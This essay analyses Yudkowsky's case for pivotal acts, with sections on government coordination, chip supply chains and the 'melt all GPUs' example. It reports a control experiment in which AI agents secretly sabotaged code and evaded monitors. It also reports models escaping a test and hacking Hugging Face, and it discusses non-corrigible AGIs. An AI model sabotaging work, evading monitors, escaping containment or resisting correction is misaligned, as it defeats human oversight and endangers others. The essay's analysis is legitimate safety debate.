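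A defender who finds a flaw must also fix it everywhere without breaking anything. An attacker needs only one unrepaired computer and does not care what crashes. Linford (2026), in *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck*, reports that bank executives and the National Security Agency privately told Congress in November that hurried repairs of flaws found by AI had caused recent outages. A stronger AI might write better repairs, but banks would still have to test and install them.

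The lag between leaders and followers is therefore also the time defenders have to prepare. UK AISI draws this conclusion from its figure of four to seven months for the lag, and calls the window short. In early December, after recent advances in code-breaking, American security agencies and eight large technology companies called for a rapid move to encryption that could withstand quantum computers. Zvi discusses the episode in *AI #197* and remarks that some future surprises could be terrifying if American companies' closed models did not have a large lead. A lead of several months helps defenders repair a browser, but replacing the world's encryption takes years.

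Byrnes's second reason, trust, is also a practical problem. An AI that defends the world's software has to change that software, and somebody has to check that it does nothing else. Clark describes an experiment by Imperial College London and UK AISI in which AI agents did legitimate programming work while secretly pursuing a second task, such as stealing a password-like key. When the agents spread the secret task over several changes to the code, the weakest standard monitor missed 93% of the successful attacks, and four monitors working together still missed 47%. Operators who cannot rule out sabotage by their own AI have good reason to restrict it closely, which slows its defensive work.

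Deterrence is less promising than it sounds, because it works on people who know they are doing something forbidden. Yudkowsky's reckless developers expect their AGI to be profitable and harmless, so a threat to punish them *if it kills people* gives them no reason to stop. A threat to punish them for building it at all might work, but carrying it out would still mean disabling a rival.

A growing lead is more promising, because it could outweigh the other problems. An aligned AI that is years ahead might find defences that nobody has thought of. But the lead has to grow faster than the number of places that need defending, and the operators have to keep making their own AI more capable while keeping it aligned at each new level. A pivotal act would pose roughly the same alignment problem. Defence has the advantage that it can begin with modest AIs and does some good even if it is never finished.

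Byrnes lists several extreme measures that might work. They include preventing all AGIs by force, building a massive defence system, and relying on friendly AGIs that are not corrigible, meaning that people could not correct them or shut them down. Such AGIs could defend us without waiting for permission. Only the first measure, prevention by force, necessarily stops rivals from building AGI. If Byrnes is right, ordinary precautions will not protect the world, but it does not follow that disabling rivals is the only thing that would, and he does not conclude that one laboratory must destroy everybody else's chips.

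The scale of the defences needed depends on the attack they must stop. A software repair costs almost nothing to copy, so one good defender can protect millions of computers. Protection against physical attacks has to exist wherever people live, and somebody has to pay for it and build it before the attack comes. A laboratory with an aligned AGI could design such protection by itself, but it would need governments to put it in place within the months or years that the laboratory's lead lasts, unless the AGI could also build it without anyone's help.

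## Will governments and laboratories fail to stop unaligned AGI?

Defending the world against unaligned AGI and stopping everyone from building it would both require governments' help. In 2021 Yudkowsky expected governments to do almost nothing in time, and he did not think the laboratories could make up for their inaction. Since then, AI companies have asked for limits on themselves and politicians have drafted several, but the strongest of these were still proposals in early December 2026.

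### Why Yudkowsky expected so little

Yudkowsky described the time left before AGI as a common resource that researchers use up by publishing, since the researcher gets the rewards and everyone is left with less time. He thought it futile to wish that everyone would act against their incentives, because almost nobody would give up nice things to avoid contributing to the end of the world. So he asked DeepMind only to let researchers keep quiet without penalty, and hoped that a few unusually intelligent ones would do so.

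The problem resembles overfishing, except that fishing crews can see the fish running out. Many AI developers expected large profits and no disaster, so an agreement would have looked to them like giving up money for nothing. In the bad equilibria that Yudkowsky's book describes, most people already want the problem solved and only need a way to act together. Here, somebody would also have to persuade those developers that the danger was real.

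Public fear might do that, but Yudkowsky did not trust it to push in a useful direction. He imagined officials using it to argue that their own country must have AGI first, so that the good side wins. His example was the genetic modification of humans, where the public disliked even the beneficial uses and drove the science into other countries. The anonymous invitee he was answering had offered the same example as a success, since public hostility had probably slowed the research by more than three months. Both descriptions can be true, because a crude taboo can govern a technology poorly and still delay it.

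He could imagine a better route, in which national-security officials explain to their foreign counterparts that stealing AGI code and running it would be as bad as a full nuclear launch. He was not sure this could work in real life, and asked anyone tempted to try it to talk to him first, because attracting security agencies' attention could easily backfire.

### Two lessons from COVID-19

In a discussion with Ngo on 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky's best example of governments cooperating was the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union both avoided steps that might lead to a full nuclear exchange and installed a direct line between their leaders. He took this as the upper limit of what governments can achieve together, and doubted that today's governments could install such a line if they didn't already have one.

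His simplest guess about how governments would react to AGI was "They don't." He expected them to prepare for it about as well as they had prepared for the 2007 mortgage crisis before any mortgages defaulted. He put the chance of this above 50% for any one government, such as the American or the British.

If governments did react, he expected them to do exactly the wrong thing in some unpredictable way. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the FDA stopped hospitals from using their own tests for the virus while the official tests were giving bad results. He did not think anyone could have predicted that particular mistake, but someone who shared his expectation would not have been surprised by it.

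Ngo suggested another lesson, that governments will restrict new technology at colossal expense to avoid even a small risk of great harm. Yudkowsky called this absurdly optimistic. The hospitals' tests were well established, and the ban on them did far more harm than it could have prevented. If Ngo's rule were true, governments would also have agreed on a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more infectious or deadly in order to study them, but they had not.

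Ngo answered that he wasn't making a prediction but objecting that Yudkowsky chose the pessimistic interpretation every time. He asked what could have led anyone to forecast that many countries would impose lockdowns of unprecedented severity. Yudkowsky admitted that he had expected the virus to spread unchecked and hadn't realised that lockdowns were an option.

That admission deserves more weight than it got in the conversation. Within about two months of the first warnings, governments adopted a policy that someone who works on catastrophic risk had not thought possible. That was too slow for a virus, but it would be fast enough for AGI if a clear warning came a year ahead. Also, the FDA's mistake was to restrict too much. A regulator that was equally restrictive with AGI projects would hinder AI companies but might benefit everyone else.

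Some countries also handled COVID-19 much better than others. By mid-2022 it had killed about eight times as many Americans per head as Australians, so ordinary governments were capable of a competent response. But Australia could close its border to the virus, and no country can shut out an AGI that kills everyone. Safety from AGI therefore depends on the most careless country able to build one. AGI is also a harder problem because health officials knew about earlier pandemics, had cheap remedies such as masks, and did not face an opponent that could plan against them.

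Soares traced part of the disagreement to timing. He thought Ngo expected governments to face the problem after a century's worth of progress in a decade and a couple of warning shots, meaning accidents that make the danger plain without ending the world. He thought Yudkowsky expected the crisis almost immediately, with chatbots that talk like people as the only warning. Yudkowsky said he expected AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were on the market, though two months later he said only that this would not surprise him. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers, and governments have had more time and more warning than he allowed for.

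### How much effort would it take?

On 25 September 2021, Ngo tried to make the disagreement measurable. For any measure against the risk from AGI, he asked how seriously decision-makers would have to take the risk before they adopted it, and how powerful and competent they would have to be for it to work. He lumped the two together as the "amount of competent power applied" and used past efforts, mostly American ones, as rough marks on a scale:

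1. bans on chemical and biological weapons;
2. the response to COVID-19, including vaccines, lockdowns and mask mandates;
3. nuclear non-proliferation, including various treaties, the Nunn-Lugar programme to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, and Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges;
4. the International Space Station, which cost the United States about $75 billion;
5. climate change, on which it had spent over $154 billion, "but not very effectively";
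6. the Apollo programme, which cost $156 billion in 2019 dollars and employed 400,000 people at its peak;
7. the First World War;
8. the Second World War.

Ngo then made three guesses, which he called wild speculations. The United States and China would need about as much competent power to keep every other country from leading in AI as it takes to ban chemical and biological weapons. Enforcing a ban on AIs above some level of autonomy would take the two countries about as much as the fight against climate change. A joint AGI project in good faith would take about as much as the Apollo program. He had been surprised to read that President Kennedy offered the Soviet Union a joint Moon mission, and that Khrushchev reportedly came close to accepting.

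Yudkowsky thought only an effort at the top of the scale would be enough. He wrote that an effort like the Second World War "starts to buy significant amounts of time", but "will not be reached, nor approached, before the world ends". He called Ngo's first guess wholly false and raised it to the First World War, because the United States and China would have to threaten countries that had been their allies. Those countries were making money from chip factories and data centres, and would be especially unwilling to close them under a treaty that let the two powers keep advancing.

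Ngo's forecast did not meet his own requirements. He thought governments and society would probably put as much competent effort into AGI as they had into COVID-19, and that matching the effort on climate change was plausible but unlikely. On his scale, an effort the size of the COVID-19 response would be enough only for his first measure, which leaves the United States and China free to build an unaligned AGI themselves. He acknowledged that the levels required were too high to justify the optimism with which he had started the debate. By then the two men agreed that governments would probably do too little, but they still disagreed about how much would be enough.

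A single scale also leaves out what makes cooperation hard. Apollo was enormously expensive, but one government could decide on it without anyone having to give anything up, whereas a weapons ban costs little but needs the consent of nearly everyone. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint, calling it weird to rate a joint project that two governments could simply agree on as harder than imposing conditions on unwilling countries. In his view, the difficulty rises with the number of countries, how completely each must comply, and how much its leaders and public dislike the idea.

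### One supply chain

Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, changed Yudkowsky's mind on one part of this. Yudkowsky had compared a ban on AI to a ban on advanced metal-forging, meant to stop anyone from overtaking the United States and China in making aircraft. Shulman agreed that AI would be much harder to ban than chemical weapons. But people forge metal cheaply all over the world, while the most advanced chips come from a single supply chain. If AGI needs a great many of those chips, whoever controls the chain can control who builds it, but this advantage disappears if AGI needs very little computing.

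The narrowest point in the supply chain is ASML, a Dutch company that makes the lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips. On 4 October Yudkowsky wrote that he had "updated somewhat" and that controlling the supply of AI chips might be possible with cooperation on the level of the First World War instead of the Second. He worried that this control would not last, since other countries could copy the supply chain, perhaps settling for chips one or two generations older. Stopping them by force would mean military threats against former allies, which would again require cooperation on the level of the Second World War.

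How long copying would take therefore matters a great deal. Shulman noted that China had spent tens of billions of dollars on its own chip industry and captured only part of the market for older chips, though a trillion dollars would give it a much better chance. One of ASML's best machines has over 100,000 parts, and much of the knowledge of how to make them is unwritten and held only by its suppliers. Shulman guessed that if ASML and its suppliers vanished, the world would not rebuild that capacity within two years but would within ten, which Yudkowsky found reasonable.

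Both men were guessing, and Yudkowsky said his knowledge was limited, but the concession is still important. About a month earlier, he had told the anonymous invitees that he did not know how to slow the next competitor by more than a couple of years, even in plausible best cases. A chip lock that lasted between two and ten years would delay competitors for longer.

Shulman also suggested that the leading powers could reduce the political difficulty by sharing the benefits of AI with their allies and letting allied inspectors monitor American projects. When Yudkowsky raised his objection about former allies, he assumed a treaty that offered them nothing.

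### Why some bans hold

Yudkowsky thought the ban on chemical weapons was easier because people hated the weapons, the public and its leaders saw a common interest in nobody having them, and no industry depended on them. Shulman added that they were not much use in war, and that some governments had still used them after the ban. He said the ban on biological weapons failed completely. After agreeing to it, the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history, and the United States could not be sure that the programme existed.

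A year later, Soares made the pessimistic case more fully in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022). Commenters on the LessWrong post looked for bans that had worked. One recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg's conclusion that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them". Sandberg's examples included chemical weapons, human cloning and CFCs, ozone-damaging gases for which industry had good substitutes.

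Nuclear weapons fit this rule poorly, because many governments had strong reasons to want them and few have built them. The usual explanation is that both superpowers wanted to stop the spread and could pressure the many smaller states they protected. Uranium and centrifuges were also hard to get. For AGI, the nearest equivalents are an agreement between the United States and China and control of advanced chips. Some control of chips already exists. But AI companies have a financial motive that was absent with nuclear weapons, because they hope to earn more with each stronger model.

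A non-proliferation agreement needs some way for each side to see what the other is doing. Biological weapons work fits in an ordinary laboratory, and the Soviet programme stayed hidden. Training the largest AI models takes buildings full of chips and a lot of electricity, so for now it should be easier to detect than biological work. That could change if better software let people train a dangerous model on far fewer chips.

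### Gain-of-function research as a test

Soares argued that banning gain-of-function research was a practice run for coordinating on AI, and a far easier one. Governments fund much of the research, and only a handful of researchers badly want it to continue, whereas enormous economic forces favour AI. Everyone had also just seen a pandemic kill tens of millions of people. If the world could not ban this research after such a warning, he wrote, it would not coordinate on AI. In October 2022 he judged that people had tried and achieved "approximately nothing".

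The US government had already stopped funding some of this research in 2014 and, according to Econlib, lifted the moratorium in December 2017. The moratorium covered only federal funding and did not make the research illegal.

US policy on gain-of-function research has changed since Soares wrote. According to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, years of technical argument in journals and agencies led to a new federal framework in May 2024, which tried to balance the benefits of the research against its risks. Officials were still putting it into practice when Donald Trump won the presidency again, with advisers who wanted the research banned. In May 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China. It also required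 agencies to suspend funding for such work in the United States until a stricter policy replaced the 2024 framework.

"Approximately nothing" is therefore out of date, but the order falls far short of the effective, worldwide ban Yudkowsky had in mind. It works mainly through federal grants, another president could revoke it, and it does not bind foreign governments that pay for their own research. It also came five years after the pandemic began, and more because the government changed than because experts gradually won the argument. A government that acted on AGI abruptly after a five-year delay could easily be too late.

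This test may be weaker evidence about AI than Soares thought. COVID-19 was a clear warning about pandemics, but it was a warning about gain-of-function research only if the virus came from a laboratory, and scientists never settled whether it did. The agency that funded much of the research also helped oversee it and had reasons to defend it. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objected in the discussion that governments are large and erratic, and can fail at one task while succeeding at a harder one. Slowing the spread of nuclear weapons was probably harder than banning this research would be, and governments did much better at it.

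Other commenters pointed to strong government responses to the 9/11 attacks, the Y2K computer bug and loose Soviet weapons. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that AGI is harder than anything governments have ever managed, so examples of ordinary success don't help much. He thought that to rely on governments, we would need signs that outsiders can make one perform better than any government has before. That standard follows only if an agreement sufficient to stop unaligned AGI would be that demanding, which depends on the question of chips discussed earlier.

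*Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans* suggests that campaigners could learn skills from winning a ban on gain-of-function research and then apply them to AI. Its author vaguely remembered that leading biosecurity experts were not very interested, because they saw easier ways to make progress. If so, the lack of a ban partly reflects where people put their effort, and is weaker evidence that governments would have refused one.

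### Laboratories ask for brakes

Several people who answered Soares expected a warning shot, meaning an alarming accident, to change the behaviour of AI laboratories, whatever governments did. One commenter cited a prediction market that gave only a 7% chance of a prominent event making mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028.

Something like this happened in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company, as Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. That company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains that the models were taking a test of hacking skill and concluded that Hugging Face might have the answers.

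The following week, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that soon had more than 1,200 signatures. They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". The letter doesn't mention the hack, so the hack may have had little to do with it. Whatever the cause, the 7% for the change in attitude now looks much too low.

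The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and senior people at Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the idea. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the world might have to slow AI down to give society time to adapt. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had recently called for an international body to set standards for new models, with support from Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella. In 2021 Yudkowsky had hoped for this attitude from a few top people at DeepMind and Anthropic.

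However, the letter asks for tools for slowing AI development without asking anyone to use them. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, calls it the most important open letter in years and thinks so many people could sign because they only had to agree that the world should be able to slow down if necessary. The signers disagreed about much else. The OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred planning to panicking. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines wanted laboratories to start designing the tools voluntarily, before the government got involved.

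Signing did not put the companies at a competitive disadvantage, and they kept racing. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him. In November Anthropic and OpenAI released their strongest public models within about ten days of each other.

The theory of bad equilibria predicts this behaviour, though it also looks like hypocrisy. According to the letter, each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. That month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed that a laboratory should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. New models have typically held first place on Epoch AI's index for about seven weeks, so a company that adopted the rule alone could expect a competitor to overtake it during the wait. If the rule bound every company, their ranking might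 hardly change.

Companies cannot easily write such a rule themselves, because an agreement among competitors to slow down can look like a cartel. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks about safety. Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. Whatever the courts decide, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the talks that Schulman wanted.

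### What governments had done by December 2026

Amodei's November plan would have the government bind the laboratories through mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a power to block risky training, though he opposed a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies wanted rules that would protect them from competition. His suspicion has some basis, because rules that only rich companies can afford to follow do protect those companies. But a rule that benefits the leading companies can still reduce the danger, and if the argument about rivals is right, having fewer competitors would help.

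Three major proposals were before Congress or in draft by 4 December. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in strength:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
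- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow.

Approval before release would come too late to prevent the danger Yudkowsky describes, because an unaligned AGI could escape or act while its developer was still testing it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the argument requires, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. In 2025 and 2026, five developers caught up with GPT-5 in nine months.

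California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. These laws may make careless developers more careful, but neither bans building AGI.

On 30 November British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office says he will use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. So far this is an invitation to negotiate, but it goes well beyond the most that Yudkowsky suggested in 2021, which was that cabinet officials from two governments might hold a discussion.

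The most important agreement would be one between the United States and China, and there has been little sign of it. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but they set no limit on how powerful an AI either country could build.

Export controls have done more to constrain actual developers. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them, and it has tightened and loosened the rules several times since. The controls show that a government can use the narrow supply chain Shulman described, and can get the allies that make the machines to help. But they are meant to keep China behind, and they leave American laboratories free to build whatever they can. They also give China a strong reason to develop its own supply chain, which would make the controls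 less useful in any later agreement.

This is close to the national race that Yudkowsky feared public alarm would produce, except that governments began it before the public was very alarmed. When commenters on Soares's essay took comfort in Washington treating AI as a national security matter, another replied that this could simply mean building the dangerous AI first to beat China.

### Will they agree, and would it be enough?

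The weak reading of the coordination premise is that governments and laboratories will not agree to stop the groups that are catching up, and so far they have not agreed to do so. If somebody builds an AGI within the next year or two, Yudkowsky's prediction will probably be right, because even the promising proposals would take longer than that to pass and take effect.

But he was partly wrong about the reason. He expected builders who saw no danger and governments that paid no attention. In 2026 the people running several leading laboratories said publicly that the danger was real, and kept building because their competitors did. A law can solve the problem of competition more easily than it can solve disbelief, since companies that want to slow down together have less reason to fight a rule that slows them all. The weak reading is much less likely to hold over ten years than over two. Somebody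 who gave it a 95% probability in 2021 should give it less now, and much less again if even one law stopped a risky training run.

The strong reading is that even an agreement would fail unless governments were prepared to go to war over it. How plausible this is depends on how long the agreement has to last. Suppose that the United States, China and the countries that supply chipmaking machines agreed to stop making advanced AI chips and to watch the large data centres. An outsider would then have to rebuild the supply chain, which Shulman thought would take the whole world more than two years. Refusing to sell machines and parts might be enough for the first few years, without threatening anyone.

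Better software would slowly undermine limits on hardware. If the computing needed for an AGI halves every 15 months, the rate Yudkowsky used in 2021, it falls about threefold in two years and 256-fold in ten. If it halves every eight months, as the comparison between GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 suggests, it falls eightfold in two years and more than 30,000-fold in ten. Chips that people already owned could eventually be enough, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller collections of them. Researchers would probably improve software more slowly if they had fewer chips for experiments and stopped publishing, but an agreement meant to last for decades would have to restrict research as well as hardware. Yudkowsky's talk of military threats is much more plausible for an agreement that restricts both.

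So the strong reading is plausible for a permanent ban but poorly supported for a halt of a few years. Most of the doubt about a short halt is about whether Washington and Beijing would agree to one. Yudkowsky would answer that a few years would help little if nobody can align an AGI by the end of them. That is a reason to doubt that a halt would save us, but it applies equally to a pivotal act, because a team would have to solve the same problem before it could safely attempt one, and probably in less time.

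## What does the "melt all GPUs" example show?

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is melting all the world's GPUs. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip first designed for computer graphics, which need many simple calculations at once. Training an AI takes the same kind of arithmetic on a far larger scale, so companies now make chips especially for it. The act would also have to cover the ones that are not strictly GPUs, such as Google's TPU.

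Yudkowsky gave the example at the start of his conversation with Ngo on 5 September 2021. In it, a team has its AGI design microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread through the open air, melt any AI chips they find and do nothing else. Because the machines copy themselves, the team only has to make the first few. Once the chips are gone, nobody can train an unaligned AGI. Yudkowsky did not explain how such machines would work, and he does not think a team with an AGI should choose this act.

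### Why choose an example he rejects?

*AGI Ruin* calls burning all GPUs a "mild overestimate" of the power a team would need. Every pivotal act Yudkowsky knows of lies outside the Overton window, the range of policies people can propose in public without being dismissed. If he named the act he prefers, he would have to defend it, so he chose an example he can truthfully say he doesn't advocate. This only works if the example is an overestimate, because if burning all GPUs were the easiest act that worked, it would be the right one to choose, and he could no longer truthfully deny advocating it.

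Yudkowsky says that melting all GPUs is not the act he has in mind, but he told Ngo that the actual one is also outside the Overton window. Someone who objects to a laboratory destroying other people's property, or overruling every government on Earth, will not be reassured that it would do so in some other way.

He says he rejects the example because it is needlessly hard to align. The machines would have to work outdoors, all over the world, among countless things their designers never listed. They would have to tell AI chips from other electronics, leave people and hospitals unharmed, and eventually stop copying themselves. A mistake in any of these could be catastrophic.

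The hardest part of the instruction is "do nothing else". *AGI Ruin* compares it to building a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, which is impossible because whatever the system learns about driving red cars works on blue cars too. In the same way, an AI that can design machines to find and melt chips can also design machines to attack other things, so its builders have to make it refrain from doing so. Yudkowsky likens running such an AGI to running a nuclear core, which stays safe only as long as the features that prevent a meltdown keep working.

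Ngo suggested that the pivotal act could be to have an AGI make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought this would be more dangerous than having it design tiny machines, because the AGI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He hoped that if humanity survives at all, it will be by using a superintelligence only for engineering on that tiny scale. His preferred act therefore probably also involves tiny machines, but with a simpler job than searching the whole planet.

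### A test for alignment proposals

Yudkowsky also uses the example to test other people's alignment proposals, asking how each would align a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. He says many clever-sounding proposals fail this test because the system either could not do anything so powerful or would not be easy to align if it could.

Suppose a laboratory trains an AI by having people rate its answers. This can work for a chatbot, because people can judge most of the answers and a bad one does limited harm. But people could not judge a design for chip-melting machines by reading it, and the laboratory could not test the design by building the machines, because they might kill everyone. It would have to train the AI on safe tasks and hope that its good behaviour carried over to a dangerous one, and anyone who proposes the rating method has to explain why that would happen.

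This is a useful question to ask anyone who says that alignment is nearly solved. But it is a fair test of every proposal only if saving the world takes an AI that powerful, which is the no-weak-act premise. If a weaker AI could save the world, a method that works only on weaker AIs might be enough. So the fact that proposals fail this test is not evidence for the premise.

The test may also be too strict by Yudkowsky's account. He thinks the example only mildly overestimates the power required, but he told Ngo that melting the GPUs would take "tons and tons of alignment work" that a better act would avoid. So a method could be too weak to control self-copying machines outdoors and still be good enough for the act he has not named.

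### Can a secret act set a minimum?

If melting all GPUs would work, the example puts an upper limit on how powerful an AI needs to be to perform a pivotal act. The no-weak-act premise needs a lower limit, because it says that every act that would work takes a dangerously powerful AI. One example can't establish that, since a less powerful AI might be able to perform a different act that would also work.

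Yudkowsky gets from the example to the easiest pivotal act by calling the example a "mild" overestimate of the power needed. If the easiest act takes only slightly less power than melting all GPUs, then it too is far beyond any passively safe AI. But we can't check that the overestimate is mild without knowing the easiest act, and he has not told us what he thinks it is. We know only that it is easier to align than the example, not how much easier. The easier it is, the weaker the case that every pivotal act requires an AI that could kill everyone.

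There are good reasons to keep such a plan secret, since publishing it would warn its targets and might help someone with worse motives. But a secret plan can persuade others only as far as they trust the person vouching for it. Yudkowsky knows a great deal about this subject, but he admitted that he had not realised lockdowns were an option before governments imposed them. He could have overlooked an easier act in the same way.

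Readers can still test any publicly described act by asking whether a rival could build an AGI six months later anyway. *AGI Ruin* rests most of its case on this question, and the secret act adds little to that case. Readers can also check whether melting all GPUs would be enough, which depends on how many there are and how quickly people could replace them.

### Forty million chips

The five largest designers of AI chips had shipped about 20 million of them by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Because some chips are much faster than others, researchers usually measure the total in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that chips worth about 16 million H100s were running at the end of 2025, and that several million more had been sold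 but were probably not yet installed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the running total would be about 42 million H100s by the end of 2026.

According to Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*, these figures cover only dedicated AI chips from five designers. They leave out the graphics cards in people's gaming computers, which anyone trying to melt every GPU would also have to find.

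The chips are highly concentrated in a few places and a few hands:

- **Sites.** Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 99 of them, and the largest holds the equivalent of nearly 1.5 million H100s. Together they had about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, though the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%.
- **Owners.** Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the capacity at the end of 2025, as Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* found.
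- **Countries.** Since 2022, 72% of the capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.
- **Manufacture.** One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips.

Yudkowsky's statement that GPUs are everywhere is true of the chips in general, but nearly half of the capacity that matters most is in about a hundred known places. Epoch AI finds these places using satellite images, building permits and news reports, so locating them doesn't require superhuman intelligence.

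This makes the first half of the world's AI chips easier to disable than the example suggests, but it helps much less with the second half, which includes chips in many smaller data centres that nobody has catalogued. Some owners also hide their chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls, but the true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If researchers are this unsure about chips that a government was trying to stop, a team could not easily know when it had found every chip.

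Disabling 99% of the chips would not put large training runs out of reach. The remaining 1% would be equivalent to about 400,000 H100s. If somebody brought them together and ran them at a third of their rated speed, they could do all the computation used to train GPT-4 in under a day. Repeating the training of Grok 4, which used about 24 times as much, would take around three weeks. An AGI might need far more than either.

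The power needed also depends on who is acting. A laboratory working alone would have to overcome or evade the owners of every data centre and the governments that protect them. The American and Chinese governments could reach about four fifths of the capacity with laws and inspectors instead of microscopic machines. "Melt all GPUs" is therefore a mild overestimate of the power needed only if those governments will not help, so the example relies on the coordination premise and cannot support it.

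### Could anyone build the machines in time?

Some critics think that even a team with a perfectly aligned superintelligence could not melt all GPUs soon enough to be useful. An engineer in the online debate over pivotal acts estimated that, for every hardware and software system he had helped build, thinking of a solution was less than 1% of the work and the rest was making it work. A superintelligence could find the solution instantly and still leave most of the schedule unchanged.

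On this view, a new kind of machine needs new factories, which need special equipment that somebody has to design and build first. Ordinary electronic parts took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive in normal times, and some took over a year during the chip shortage of the early 2020s. Yudkowsky estimates that the first teams would have between three months and two years. At normal delivery times, a single order of parts could take up all of the three months, and two years would allow only seven or eight orders in a row. Each failed test may require another order, and even a flawless design can fail a test because a contractor connected the wrong wires.

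A project on this scale would also be hard to hide. It would cost billions of dollars and employ many people, some of whom would talk. Rivals would try to hire its staff, and a government might seize the project before it was finished.

The machines would also have to work almost everywhere. The engineer compared this to the Stuxnet worm. Its makers, probably two governments, knew exactly which Iranian centrifuges they were attacking, and by his estimate they still destroyed only about a tenth of them. A pivotal act would have to destroy a far larger share of many kinds of chips in many countries, and the owners would start protecting their chips as soon as they noticed the first losses.

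The usual reply is that the objection assumes a human designer, when the example involves a superhuman one. People need many rounds of testing partly because they reason slowly, make mistakes and learn little from each experiment. A much better mind might learn more from existing data, plan for several possible results at once and find a route that avoids new factories. Similarly, astronomers worked out what the sun is made of by studying its light, which someone in 1500 might have thought impossible without taking a sample.

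Self-copying machines are supposed to avoid the need for factories. If each machine makes one copy of itself per round, a single machine becomes more than a billion after 30 rounds, so nearly all the difficulty is in making the first one that works. Living cells prove that tiny things can copy themselves, but not that anyone could design a new kind without testing it. Critics think existing data lacks the necessary facts about new molecules, and that no amount of intelligence could make up for this. Nobody knows how much testing a superintelligence would need, so Yudkowsky's premise that a powerful aligned AGI could stop everyone is plausible at best.

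The objection weakens the case for fearing unaligned AGI as well as the case for pivotal acts, because an unaligned AGI that wanted to do without humans would have to do the same slow engineering. If that takes decades, a rival's AGI is much less of an emergency, and there may be time to notice it and respond. If it takes weeks, both the danger and the pivotal act are realistic.

But melting the GPUs is harder than killing everyone. The team has to finish before its rivals catch up, and its machines must destroy the chips while leaving everything else intact. An unaligned AGI could hide and wait for years, and it would not have to spare anybody. So engineering could be fast enough for an unaligned AGI to kill us but too slow for the team to carry out a pivotal act in time.

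### How long would the act have to last?

Suppose the machines melted every AI chip but left the chip factories alone and then stopped. The stock of AI chips now doubles in about nine months, so if the factories kept to their recent pace, they would replace all the melted chips in about that time. Replacing only the chips at the 99 known sites would take about five months. Taken literally, then, melting all GPUs once would cause little delay.

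In an online discussion in 2021, Yudkowsky said that the machines would also have to prevent anyone from building a new system with more than one GPU in a network. He thought this would suspend AGI development until somebody chose to allow it again.

Keeping the ban in force would be harder than the first strike. Ordinary processors can do much of the same work, if more slowly. Chip designers could study how the machines recognise an AI chip and design one that the machines miss. The machines could destroy a wider range of computers, but people depend on those computers for food deliveries, medicine and much else. Yudkowsky's supporters answer that a team with this much power could respond to each new workaround. That is reasonable, but the ban would then have to be enforced permanently, and the AI enforcing it would have to stay aligned the whole time.

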